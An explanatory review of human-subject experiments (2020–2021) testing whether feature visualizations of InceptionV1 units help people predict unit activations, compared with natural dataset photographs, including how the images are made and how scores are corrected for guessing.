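# Human-subject studies of whether feature visualizations help people predict model behaviour

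## Feature visualizations and the claims made for them (2009 to 2019)

A feature visualization is a synthetic image made to activate one part of a neural network as strongly as possible. Researchers use these images to find out what that part responds to, most often in networks that classify photographs. The method dates from 2009, and by 2017 some of its developers were arguing that it reveals what causes a network's internal responses. Experiments can test whether people learn this from the images by asking participants who have seen them to predict how the network will respond to a new input. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first such experiment in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020).

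### Units and activations

An image classifier takes a photograph as a grid of numbers and outputs a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "volcano" or "bell pepper". It typically has 10 to 30 layers of neurons between input and output. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that photograph. Training adjusts the weights, over millions of examples, until the scores fit the labels. Nobody chooses what a neuron in the middle layers should respond to, so researchers have to find out after training.

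Much of the early work concerns InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in the image. All the neurons that share one set of weights form a channel. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) average a channel's activations over all positions and call the result a unit. Most other experiments on people do the same.

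*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of units in an early layer that activate strongly for curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each unit for a different orientation. As the researchers rotate a photograph of such a curve, one unit's activation gradually falls and the unit for the next orientation starts to respond.

### How the image is made

Training keeps the photographs fixed and changes the weights. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the photograph. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, set this up as an optimization problem. Write x for an image, a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on that image, and ‖x‖ for the overall size of the pixel values. The image they wanted was

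x* = argmax a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

or in words, the image with the highest activation among all images of one fixed size ρ. Without the constraint, the procedure could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger. For a unit in the first layer, which simply takes a weighted sum of the pixels, the answer is the set of weights itself, scaled to size ρ. Deeper units have no such neat solution, and there Erhan and colleagues climbed towards one step by step. They filled an image with random values and computed the gradient, which gives for every pixel how much the activation would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly. They moved all the pixels a small step in that direction, rescaled the image, and repeated until the activation had more or less stopped growing.

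Their networks were small and were trained on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They started the optimization from nine random images and were surprised that most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. They concluded that a unit's response seems to have one dominant maximum, and that the image producing it characterizes the unit well.

On classifiers of full-sized photographs the bare procedure fails. It does find images with very high activations, but to a person they are noise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, print one that a well-known network classifies as a bell pepper and in which no human would recognize anything. The usual remedy is a regularizer, a penalty for looking unlike a photograph:

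x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

Here a(x) is again the activation, and R(x) is a number that grows as the image becomes less natural by some chosen measure. A common choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so that speckled images pay a high price and smooth ones a low price. Each step of the climb then has two parts:

new x = x + ε₁ · (gradient of a) − ε₂ · (gradient of R)

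The step sizes ε₁ and ε₂, which the researcher chooses by trial and error, control the trade-off between activation and smoothness.

Some regularizers have no explicit R. The researcher may blur the image slightly before each step, which removes fine noise before it can build up. Or the program may shift, rotate and resize the image slightly at random, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after a small displacement keep growing. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) had already reported in *Inceptionism* that, when they tried to draw a banana out of random noise, optimization alone did not work very well, but it did once they required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, with neighbouring pixels correlated.

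In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) described the method that matters most for the experiments on people. They ran 2,560 optimisation steps per image, and at each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also represented the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, and separated colours that usually vary together. This representation gave much better-looking pictures, but they were not certain whether it only sped up the optimisation or also led to a different kind of image.

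### Dataset examples and the causal claim

A simpler way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and look at those with the highest activations. These photographs are called dataset examples, and researchers commonly inspect the top nine.

Erhan and colleagues saw two difficulties with using photographs that activate a unit. Somebody has to choose how many photographs to keep and then work out what they have in common. Also, only part of each photograph may produce the activation, and it is hard to tell which part by looking. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that activates for a picture of a bird on a branch. The photograph alone doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch, and more photographs help only if some show birds without branches.

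Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used this weakness to argue for synthetic images. Optimization, they wrote, "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". To illustrate this, they showed dataset examples beside optimized images for four units from one middle layer of GoogLeNet. The captions in *Feature Visualization* are questions: baseball or stripes, animal faces or snouts, clouds or fluffiness, buildings or sky. In each pair, the photographs suggest a familiar object, while the synthetic image suggests that something narrower may be enough to activate the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues give a similar example of a unit that might respond to a dog's eye or to the whole face. Photographs can hardly show which, since nearly every photograph of a dog's eye also includes the rest of the face.

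Three years later, *Zoom In* gave the reasoning behind the claim more fully. The optimization begins with noise and changes pixels only in ways that raise the neuron's activation. Olah and colleagues therefore argued that everything in the finished image is there because it made the neuron fire more, and that this establishes a causal link. *Curve Detectors*, an article on the curve units, considers the rival hypothesis that the units respond to something that tends to accompany curves. Optimizing an image to activate a unit produces a curve, which the article treats as evidence against that hypothesis.

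This argument is good but limited. A dog's ears and eyes appear together in a photograph because of the photographer's choices, which play no part in a synthetic image. If the synthetic image shows an eye alone, the ears were evidently not needed for a high activation. But the image shows only what causes the activation in this particular network, and those causes may include things a person would call accidental. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images of dumbbells, for example, every one included a muscular arm. They supposed that the network had never been given a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The network had apparently learned to treat the arm as part of the dumbbell. In that sense the visualization was useful, because it exposed a flaw that accuracy on ordinary photographs could easily have missed.

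The 2017 article was less one-sided than its best-known sentence. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledged that dataset examples have a big advantage in variety, because a researcher can look at photographs from the whole range of activations, while optimization generally yields one extreme image. They also showed that this single image can mislead. For one unit in the layer mixed4a, it contained eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer might well conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When they added a term that pushed several synthetic images to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, which suggested a broader description, fur texture. Dataset examples broadly supported this description and included a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. However, the added term could also introduce unrelated details, including eyes,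 by pushing the images to differ.

### Early doubts

Critics first questioned whether the easily read pictures shown in publications represented all the units in a network. Borowski and colleagues trace this question to a 2015 paper by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert partly addressed it by publishing a visualization of every channel in GoogLeNet in an appendix. But a reader looking through these thousands of pictures can judge only whether each one looks meaningful, not whether its apparent meaning is correct.

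Regularizers raise a harder problem because they undermine the causal argument. The finished image maximizes a(x) − R(x), not a(x), so some of what it shows, such as a smooth patch, may be there because the penalty favours it and not because it raises the activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described the choice of regularizer as a spectrum. With no regularizer, the result is noise. Penalties on fine detail come in the middle, and they suppress real edges along with the noise. At the other end, some researchers search only among images that a second, image-generating network can produce. These look the most like photographs, which makes it unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the generator. Borowski and colleagues raise the possibility that people cannot perceive the patterns a network is truly sensitive to. If so, the regularizer makes the image legible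 by removing the patterns that cause the activation.

A unit assigns a number to every possible image, but a feature visualization shows only one image where that number is very high. If optimization produces the same dog's eye for two units, one may still give half its maximum activation to any dark round object, such as a button or a wheel, while the other gives zero to everything except eyes. Their visualizations are identical, yet the units respond differently to most photographs of buttons and wheels. Borowski and colleagues note that a feature that produces 70% of the maximal activation may never appear in the visualization. The top nine photographs can miss such features too, but a person can also look at photographs ranked lower.

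Some units also have more than one peak. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found one in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and *Zoom In* calls units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. Such units make the early finding of Erhan and colleagues, that different random starts end at the same pattern, look less reassuring. Nguyen and colleagues report the same convergence in later networks, even though researchers know of units in those networks that respond to several kinds of image, such as one that activates for both human and lion faces. Agreement between runs can mean that the unit has only one peak, or that the optimization keeps finding the same peak and missing the others.

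Nguyen and colleagues add that the image may not be specific to the unit it was optimized for. An image optimized for the label "hartebeest" is likely to also activate the "impala" unit strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. Sometimes it activates another unit more strongly than the intended one.

### Two ways to test an explanation on people

These objections show that finding feature visualizations convincing is weak evidence that they help, though they may still be useful. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) made the same complaint about interpretability research in general in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, writing that much of it rested on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed simplified experiments that lay people can do, and two of these became the templates for nearly all the work on feature visualizations.

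In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, even when that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person receives an explanation, an input and the model's output, and must say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output.

Both kinds of simulation can be applied to a single unit. In forward simulation, the participant sees a set of reference images as the explanation, either feature visualizations or dataset examples, and picks which of two new query images activates the unit more. In counterfactual simulation, the experimenter alters a photograph, for example by covering part of it, and the participant predicts how the activation changes. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original proposal, participants came up with the change themselves. Zimmermann and colleagues simplified this by offering two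 ready-made changes to choose between.

The difference matters a great deal for the 2017 claim. A participant might believe that a unit responds to dogs' faces when it actually responds to dogs' eyes. Shown photographs of a dog and a teapot, this participant would still correctly pick the dog, because eyes and faces appear together in photographs. But if one copy of the dog photograph had the eyes covered and another had the muzzle and ears covered, the participant might well wrongly pick the first as activating the unit more, because it shows more of the face. A participant can therefore score highly in forward simulation after learning only a correlate of what activates the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that predicting the effect of such an intervention is central to causal understanding.

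### How to read a score

Most of these experiments use a two-alternative forced choice, in which the participant sees two options and must pick one, even if they don't know the answer. Guessing gives 50% correct on average, so a raw score makes people look better informed than they are.

A simple correction for guessing assumes that the participant either knows the answer or flips a coin. If the participant knows the answer in a share k of trials, half of the remaining 1 − k will be right by luck. The accuracy is then p = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2p − 1. For someone who gets 80 trials out of 100 right, k = 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.60, which means they knew the answer 60 times and guessed correctly in 20 of the other 40 trials. An accuracy of 60% means the participant knew the answer in only one trial in five.

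People are seldom either certain or clueless, and not all psychologists accept the assumption that they are. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* (2024) explains that the correction belongs to a theory of perception that competes with signal detection theory, which attributes an observer's bias to their criterion for responding rather than to random guessing. The formula 2p − 1 is best treated as a way to put scores on a scale from zero to perfect, not as a literal count of the trials in which someone knew the answer.

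People can also beat chance without seeing any explanation of the unit. Suppose one patch hides the only animal in a photograph and another hides a bit of empty sky. Many people will guess that the hidden animal matters more, and they will often be right. The baseline, b, is therefore the accuracy that people reach without the explanation. If p is their accuracy with it, the explanation adds p − b out of a possible 1 − b, so its share of the available improvement is (p − b)/(1 − b). When b is 0.5, this reduces to 2p − 1. Vision scientists use a formula of the same form, for instance in *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers* (2023), with the rate of lucky guesses in place of b.

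If participants with no reference images score 70% and others who see feature visualizations score 76%, the visualizations provide (0.76 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.20, or a fifth, of the possible improvement. Correcting only for chance would give 0.52, but most of that would reflect what people could do without the visualizations.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, propose the plain difference as one of several measures of how much an explanation helps people. This "explanation utility" is the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it, or 0.06 in the invented case. The difference is easier to understand than the share, but it doesn't show how much room people had to improve. An explanation that raises accuracy from 90% to 96% also has a utility of 0.06, although it removes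 more than half of people's errors. Both calculations require measuring how well people predict without the explanation.

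## Choosing which image activates a unit (2020)

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than Feature Visualizations*, used forward simulation to measure how much synthetic images help people predict a unit's activation. They included real photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised when the photographs helped more. This was the first study of its kind to ask people about units in the middle of a network rather than a model's final output, such as a label.

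### One trial

In each trial, the participant sees two real photographs, called query images, in the centre of a screen. On the right are nine reference images that activate a certain unit strongly, and on the left are nine that activate it as little as possible. The reference images are either all synthetic or all real photographs, and some trials have none. One of the query images also activates the unit strongly, and the participant has to pick it.

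Participants choose a query image by clicking one of its three confidence ratings, 1 ("not confident"), 2 ("somewhat confident") or 3 ("very confident"). There is no time limit, but the computer records response times. After each answer, a green frame appears around the correct image. Lay participants in particular said this feedback helped them learn new strategies.

A neuron normally replaces a negative total with zero, but the team recorded activations before that step, so a unit could have a negative value. The weakly activating photographs on the left are the ones with the lowest values. To make weakly activating synthetic images, the team optimized the pixels to lower the activation instead of raising it.

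The first author told lay participants that a "computer program" had favourite and non-favourite images, and asked which of the two central images would also be a favourite. This explanation didn't mention units or activations. On their project page, Borowski and colleagues describe the task more simply, as choosing which central image is more similar to those on the right.

### The two experiments

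The network was InceptionV1, trained on ImageNet. Its middle part has nine blocks, each of which processes its input in four parallel branches. Three branches apply weights to patches of different sizes, and the fourth first keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The team drew units from every branch so that the result would hold for the network in general, not just for a few attractive examples.

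In Experiment I, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. The team chose 36 at random, one from each branch of each block, and picked the other nine because their visualizations looked easy to interpret. Every participant judged every unit three times: with synthetic references, with photographs and with no references. The query images were different each time, so remembering an earlier answer did not help. Half the participants saw the synthetic images before the photographs, and the rest saw them after.

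Experiment II had 23 participants, ten experts and 13 laypeople. The team used 80 randomly chosen units from five of the nine blocks, and varied the number of reference images and whether any of them were weakly activating. Both experiments took place in a darkened room, with each participant's head on a chinrest 60 centimetres from the screen.

The team ranked the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set by how strongly each activated a given unit. The weakly activating query image was always one of the 20 lowest. The strongly activating one ranked between 91st and 110th, still in the top 0.25 per cent, because of a small error in the sampling code that the team noticed only afterwards.

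Borowski and colleagues chose such extreme photographs so that people would do as well as possible and their scores would estimate an upper bound on how much the reference images can help. A person who can't tell a photograph near the top of the ranking from one at the very bottom will probably struggle with two from the middle. But someone who does well with these extremes may still be unable to predict the unit's response to most photographs. Researchers tested this in 2023 with less extreme query images.

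### Photographs against synthetic images

In Experiment I, participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic references and 92 ± 2% with photographs as references, where ± shows two standard errors across participants. Without references, they were correct in close to 50% of trials, as expected, because nothing on the screen indicated which unit the question was about, and the correct choice for the same pair of photographs could differ between units.

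The scores are easy to interpret because the baseline was so close to chance. After correcting for guessing (2p − 1, where p is the proportion of correct answers), the synthetic images provided 64% of the possible improvement and the photographs 84%. Participants were wrong about 18 times in 100 with synthetic images and 8 times in 100 with photographs. The feature visualizations therefore helped a lot, at least on this task, but showing photographs, a much simpler method that requires no optimization, led to fewer than half as many errors.

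With photographs, participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner on average, and they were very confident in those answers much more often. It is therefore unlikely that they did better with photographs merely because they took more care.

The team checked attention with catch trials, where the answer was obvious because one query image was a copy of a reference image. Participants missed 2 of 180 in Experiment I and 13 of 736 in Experiment II. Zimmermann and colleagues later repeated the comparison online with a subset of the same units. Photographs again helped people more than synthetic images, so the ranking doesn't depend on the darkened room and chinrest used in the lab.

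### Easy and difficult units

Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images in most layers and branches. Units in early layers tend to respond to stripes, colours and textures, and units in later layers to objects or their parts, but participants did well with both. Only the first and last of the nine blocks seemed slightly harder. The team had expected synthetic images to work better for early layers, where the patterns are simple, but found no such trend. They suspected that the optimization settings were partly responsible, since they had used the same settings for every layer, along with the added term that pushes several synthetic images to differ from one another.

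For example, one unit in the first block appears to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. This is surprisingly clear in the photographs, but the lines in the synthetic images seem to run in random directions. Even so, seven of ten participants answered correctly with the synthetic images, compared with eight with the photographs.

For the easiest units, all ten participants were right with both kinds of reference. These units seemed to separate recognizable things, such as dogs from humans or food from cats, or simple shapes, such as round from angular. For one of the hardest units, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic images, while nine did with photographs. For another, the numbers were reversed. Each figure is based on ten answers, so chance may explain part of these gaps, but the second unit suggests that photographs can be better on average without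 being better for every unit.

Borowski and colleagues looked for common causes among the difficult units. Sometimes the reference images were too varied to share anything obvious, or what they shared didn't match any everyday concept. Sometimes the deciding feature was tiny, such as an eye. Sometimes the cues conflicted. For one unit, the strongly activating synthetic images contained eyes and earthy colours, and the weakly activating ones contained eyes and shapes like limbs. The correct query image was a frog, which could match either set, but eight out of ten participants still chose it.

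The team admitted that they were often surprised when participants found the correct image, and didn't know how participants had done it. In interviews, participants mentioned colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations and small objects as cues, and most had changed their strategy along the way. A participant may notice that two pictures have a similar colour or texture without forming any idea of what the unit responds to. Participants could therefore have reached 92% accuracy largely by matching pictures by eye, with little understanding that they could put into words.

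### Hand-picked units

Kriegeskorte had worried that published visualizations show only the most readable units. Experiment I addressed this with nine hand-picked units. Most came from the selection in the appendix of *Feature Visualization*, and the team chose the rest from the two layers that selection did not cover.

Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units than on random ones, but the difference was not significant for synthetic images (p = .18) or for photographs (p = .59). It was significant when the team analysed both kinds of reference together (p = .035). The team concluded that any effect is small, but with ten participants and nine hand-picked units, all from the same kind of branch, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

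The result suggests that the published examples don't give a badly distorted impression of how useful the method is. People did better with photographs even on units selected because their visualizations looked clear, so unclear visualizations don't fully explain why the synthetic images helped less.

### Experts and lay participants

The team found no significant difference between experts and laypeople in Experiment II (p = .44), though they had expected experts to do better. Both groups did better with photographs, and the size of this advantage did not differ significantly between them (p = .53).

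Splitting the experts further produced no clear pattern. With synthetic images, experts more familiar with feature visualization were less accurate in Experiment I but more accurate in Experiment II. Some of these subgroups contained only one person, so both trends are weak evidence. The team had also wondered whether computational neuroscientists would do better, since many work with similar images made for the brains of monkeys and rodents, but they scored about the same as machine learning researchers.

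Thirteen laypeople and ten experts are too few to establish that the groups perform equally well, but a large gap would probably have shown up. The most likely explanation for the similar results is that the task requires little expert knowledge. Someone who knows only that a program has "favourite images" can compare colours and shapes as well as someone who has trained networks for years. This meant later researchers could recruit large numbers of people online. The result does not show that laypeople understand a network as well as experts do, because the task does not test whether someone knows what a unit is, how it contributes to the network's output or why a high activation matters.

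### One reference image or eighteen

Some publications show a single feature visualization per unit, others show several, and a few add images that activate the unit as little as possible. In Experiment II, the team compared four arrangements: one or nine strongly activating images, with or without the same number of weakly activating ones.

| Experiment | Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
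|---|---|---|---|
| I | nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| II | nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| II | one strongly activating | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

Borowski and colleagues report 65% accuracy for a single synthetic image in their abstract, but 64% in the body of the paper. With either figure, after correcting for guessing, a person who sees only one feature visualization knows the answer in roughly three trials out of ten. Someone reading an article with one picture per unit gets about the same amount of information as that person.

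Going from one reference image to eighteen raised accuracy by 8 points with synthetic images and by 18 points with photographs. Accuracy was about the same with a single photograph (73%) as with eighteen synthetic images (72%). Extra photographs may have helped more because nine photographs show the unit's preferred pattern in nine different settings, so a viewer can discard whatever changes between them. Synthetic images of the same unit may differ from each other in ways that have little to do with photographs.

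The first two rows of the table describe the same arrangement of images. The photographs scored almost the same in both experiments, but the synthetic images dropped ten points, from 82% to 72%. In the second experiment, the units were mostly new and all chosen at random, more than half of the participants were laypeople, and each participant judged 20 units per condition instead of 45. Since experts and laypeople performed alike, the choice of units is the more likely cause of the drop. The margins of error do not fully account for that choice, because they reflect how much participants differ from one another, not how much the score would change with other units. The ranking of the two kinds of reference image is well supported, but the 82% figure is less secure, so the 72% figure also matters when judging how much feature visualizations help.

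Weakly activating references can let participants answer by elimination. Some participants said that if one query image clearly resembled the pictures on the left, they chose the other. If the pictures on the left all show printed text and one query image is a page from a book, a participant can pick the other image without any idea of what activates the unit. These comments led the team to vary the arrangement in Experiment II, where photographs still gave better results when there were no weakly activating references. How far people rely on elimination became a central question only later, when researchers tested features from sparse autoencoders.

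### Participants' impressions

Before each experiment, participants also rated how intuitive they found the synthetic images. They saw synthetic images and photographs that both strongly activate a unit, and used a slider from −100 to +100 to rate how well the synthetic images explained the photographs. All three units came from the hand-picked selection in *Feature Visualization*, so the ratings should have been about as favourable as possible.

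Participants' ratings of the images varied widely from person to person and were neutral on average. In Experiment II, participants rated the images again after a long practice session with feedback, and the ratings rose significantly for only one of the three units. In conversation, participants called some synthetic images intuitive and said that others matched no concept they could understand. A few found them exhausting to look at. Four reported that their first gut feeling was more reliable than longer thought.

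These ratings are surprising given the 82%. Synthetic images can evidently help people choose correctly even when they don't find the images convincing, so asking people whether an explanation makes sense is a poor substitute for testing what they can do with it.

### Did the photographs have an unfair advantage?

The query images and the more helpful reference images were all photographs, so participants may simply have found it easier to match one photograph to another than to match a photograph to a strange, brightly coloured pattern. Borowski and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that feature visualizations are supposed to explain how a network responds to natural images, because those are the images people use networks for. If viewers sometimes fail to translate from a synthetic pattern to a photograph, that is a real shortcoming of the method.

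In practice, someone who wants to predict which ordinary photographs will activate a unit should look at other ordinary photographs rather than feature visualizations, whatever the reason photographs work better.

Both query images are photographs, so using photographs as references favours neither of them. For resemblance to produce the result, the references must look more like the strongly activating query image than like the weakly activating one. But this resemblance may lie in something that merely accompanies what activates the unit, as a dog's face accompanies its eyes.

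Shared labels would be the most obvious source of such accidental matches. If the references show nine terriers and the correct query image is another terrier, the participant only needs to recognize the breed. For their 2021 study, Zimmermann and colleagues counted the reference photographs with the same ImageNet label as the query image and found little overlap. They used 18 of the random units from Experiment I, but took the photographs from a much larger set, with roughly 600 per label instead of 50. In a larger set, more photographs with the same label can rank near the top, so the low overlap suggests that labels do not explain the earlier result either. The advantage in early layers also counts against labels as the whole explanation, because photographs that share a stripe or a texture need not show the same object. Low overlap in labels doesn't rule out matches in background, lighting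 or scenery.

The result is much weaker evidence about whether synthetic images separate causes from correlates, because participants can do well in forward simulation by relying on the correlates. In this study, the reference photographs and query images both came from ImageNet, so any habit of its photographers appeared in both. A method that shows only the cause therefore has no advantage here over one that also shows the correlates, and it may do worse because it gives people fewer cues.

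Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had foreseen something like this in *Feature Visualization*, the paper in which they developed the method. They wrote that lightly regularized images avoid misleading correlations but are "less connected to real use", while realistic ones are more likely to mislead the viewer. They also suggested that methods based on a dataset may be less helpful for understanding how a model will behave on different data. Borowski and colleagues tested people on more images from the same dataset, where dataset examples should help most. Their result refutes the idea that synthetic images are the better guide to ordinary photographs, but it left open whether they are the better guide to what causes a unit to activate or to how it responds to unfamiliar images.

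### Other differences between the conditions

The synthetic images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. One could therefore object that participants were comparing the query images with patterns that produced far higher activations than any photograph. The team tried stopping the optimization as soon as the activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images looked no more like photographs. They had less colour contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful, so matching the activations would probably not have made the synthetic images more helpful.

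Borowski and colleagues also tested only one way of making feature visualizations, on one network. They note that other methods, or settings tuned to each layer, might do better. They tested synthetic images and photographs separately, although *Feature Visualization* recommends using dataset examples to check the impression a synthetic image gives. The experiment therefore could not show whether people do better with both than with either alone.

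Comments on the paper from reviewers and audiences led the team to the question of causes. Zimmermann and colleagues name Chris Olah, first author of *Feature Visualization*, among the commenters who prompted their next study, in which they moved from forward to counterfactual simulation.

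## Predicting the effect of covering part of an image (2021)

In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues covered a photograph in two different places and asked people which version activated a unit more. If feature visualizations separate causes from correlates, as *Feature Visualization* had claimed, people who have seen them should be good at this. They were only slightly better than people who had seen no reference images, and no better than people who had seen photographs instead.

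### From knowing a cause to predicting an intervention

Correlations are enough to predict what happens when nobody interferes, but predicting the effect of interfering takes some knowledge of causes. For example, a person can reliably forecast rain from a falling barometer without knowing what causes rain. Someone who knows that the barometer needle and the rain both depend on air pressure can also predict that it would rain even if they held the needle in place.

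In the 2020 experiment, participants chose between two untouched photographs, so a dog's face was as good a clue as the dog's eyes. Zimmermann and colleagues added the interference. Write x for a photograph, a(x) for the unit's activation, and x_P for the same photograph with a patch P covered. Covering the patch lowers the activation by

a(x) − a(x_P)

If a feature visualization shows people what makes the unit activate strongly, they can look for the same thing in a photograph. They should then expect activation to drop a lot when a patch hides it and only a little when a patch hides something else. Given two patches, they should be able to say which one leaves the higher activation.

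People with feature visualizations should therefore do better than people without any references. For the 2017 claim to hold, they must also do better than people with dataset examples, which show correlates along with causes.

A low score could mean either that the synthetic image doesn't show the cause or that the viewer doesn't recognize it in an ordinary photograph. In both cases, the explanation hasn't helped. A high score is also ambiguous, because people could score well above the 2020 baseline of near 50% by using common sense about which patch matters. The condition without references therefore mattered much more here than in 2020.

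### One trial

On the left of the screen, the participant sees reference images that strongly activate a unit. On the right is a photograph that also strongly activates it, and below that are two copies of the photograph, each with a square patch covered. The participant picks the copy they think the "machine" would favour and says how confident they are.

The team explained the task with a hand-made example. The synthetic references look like birds, and the photograph shows a bird, a dog and some water. A square covers the bird in one copy and the dog in the other. The right answer is the copy with the visible bird, because it should activate the unit more.

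In the real trials, a program chose where to put the squares. Each measured 90 by 90 pixels, which is 40% of the photograph's width and height and so about 16% of its area. The program filled the square with the average colour of the pixels underneath. It compared the possible positions and kept the two extremes:

P_min = argmin a(x_P) and P_max = argmax a(x_P)

Of all positions for a square patch of this size, P_min gives the lowest activation and P_max the highest, so the difference between the two copies is as large as possible for that photograph. The two patches may overlap. The correct answer is always the copy with the patch at P_max.

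The experiment used 18 units from InceptionV1, all of which were also used in the 2020 experiment. Two came from each of the nine blocks, one from the branch that applies weights to 3-by-3 patches and one from the fourth branch, which does pooling. The photographs came from a random subset of about 600,000 ImageNet training images. For each unit, the team took query images from the 20 that activated it most and used the next most activating ones as reference photographs. With ten photographs per unit, there were 180 different pairs of covered copies.

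Grey or brown squares are unusual in photographs, so the network might have reacted to the square itself. To test this, the team compared the network's five most likely labels before and after covering, and found an overlap for 97.8% of the images. This suggests that the square did not greatly disrupt the network's output, but the test is lenient and provides less evidence about single units in the middle layers.

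### Reference images and participants

The team compared five conditions. Participants saw nine feature visualizations made by the 2017 method in the synthetic condition, photographs in the natural condition, and five photographs and four synthetic images in the mixed condition. The 2020 study had not tested a mixed condition.

For the blurred condition, the team blurred each reference photograph except for one square, which was the same size as the covering patches and placed where it kept the unit's activation highest. These references come close to showing the answer, because they show which part of each photograph activates the unit. If people struggle with ordinary photographs because they can't tell whether the unit responds to a dog's eye or to the rest of the dog, blurring should help a great deal. Participants in the last condition saw no references.

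The team recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept data from 50 people in each condition. Each participant saw only one kind of reference. Within a condition, five people judged each of the ten sets of query images, and each person answered 18 main trials, one per unit, for a total of 900 answers per condition. The team also mixed in three easy catch trials and gave feedback only during practice.

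The team set the exclusion rules before collecting data. Participants with references had to get all four practice trials right in at most five attempts. Everyone had to answer two of the three catch trials correctly and choose each side of the screen at least once. Participants with references also had to spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions and between 90 and 900 seconds on the whole experiment. The minimum times were lower for participants without references. The team paid anyone who failed a rule and offered their place to somebody else.

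People without references did not have to pass the practice trials, because without references those trials have no obvious right answer. So the other four groups were selected more strictly and often got more practice with feedback. Some of their advantage could come from this selection and practice rather than from the images. The comparison between synthetic images and photographs doesn't have this problem, because the same rules applied to both.

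Zimmermann and Borowski, the first two authors, also answered all ten sets in all five conditions to estimate the best that people could do. They knew exactly how the task worked. They saw the same query photographs repeatedly and answered the condition without references first, so repetition may have helped them a little in the later conditions.

### A fifth of the possible improvement

The table shows the percentage of correct answers (± two standard errors) and, for crowd participants, the share of the available improvement that each kind of reference produced.

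| Reference images | Crowd participants | Two experts | Share of available improvement (crowd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% | |
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% | 17.5% |
| Photographs | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% | 17.5% |
| Mixed | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% | 17.5% |
| Blurred | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% | 15% |

The conference abstract puts the synthetic condition at 68 ± 4%, while the body of the paper and Zimmermann and colleagues' project page put it at 67 ± 4%. With the higher figure, the calculation is

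(0.68 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.08/0.40 = 0.20

or a fifth of the possible improvement. Out of 100 trials, people without references get 40 wrong, and people with nine feature visualizations still get 32 or 33 wrong.

The estimate of one fifth is uncertain. If the two groups are treated as independent, the gap between 67 ± 4% and 60 ± 3% is about 7 ± 5 points, so the visualizations might provide anywhere from 5% to 30% of the available improvement. The benefit is probably real, because the condition without references was the only one that differed significantly from the others, and all four kinds of reference produced similar gains.

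The result for the blurred references is perhaps the most surprising. A sharp square marked the important part of each photograph, but participants still did no better than with whole photographs. Either they couldn't work out what the sharp squares had in common, or they could but couldn't apply it to a new picture.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain these low scores. Participants took about 4 seconds per trial without references, 6 with photographs, 7 with synthetic images and 9 with blurred ones, so they were evidently looking at the references. The two experts, who had good reason to try hard, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd. They did best with photographs, at 73%, four points above their score with synthetic images. Two people are too few for a firm conclusion, but their results don't suggest that more expertise would reveal an advantage of feature visualizations.

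### The photographs lose their lead

Before the main experiment, the team repeated the 2020 comparison on Mechanical Turk, with nine of the same 18 units and 130 people per condition. Participants chose the right photograph in 84 ± 3% of trials with natural references and 65 ± 3% with synthetic ones. This 19-point lead disappeared in the occlusion task, which ran on the same platform.

If the baseline for choosing between whole photographs was 50%, as in the laboratory, synthetic images provided 30% of the available improvement in that task and reference photographs provided 68%. Both provided 17.5% for covered patches, so the reference photographs lost a larger share of their usefulness than the synthetic images did, which is hard to see from the raw scores.

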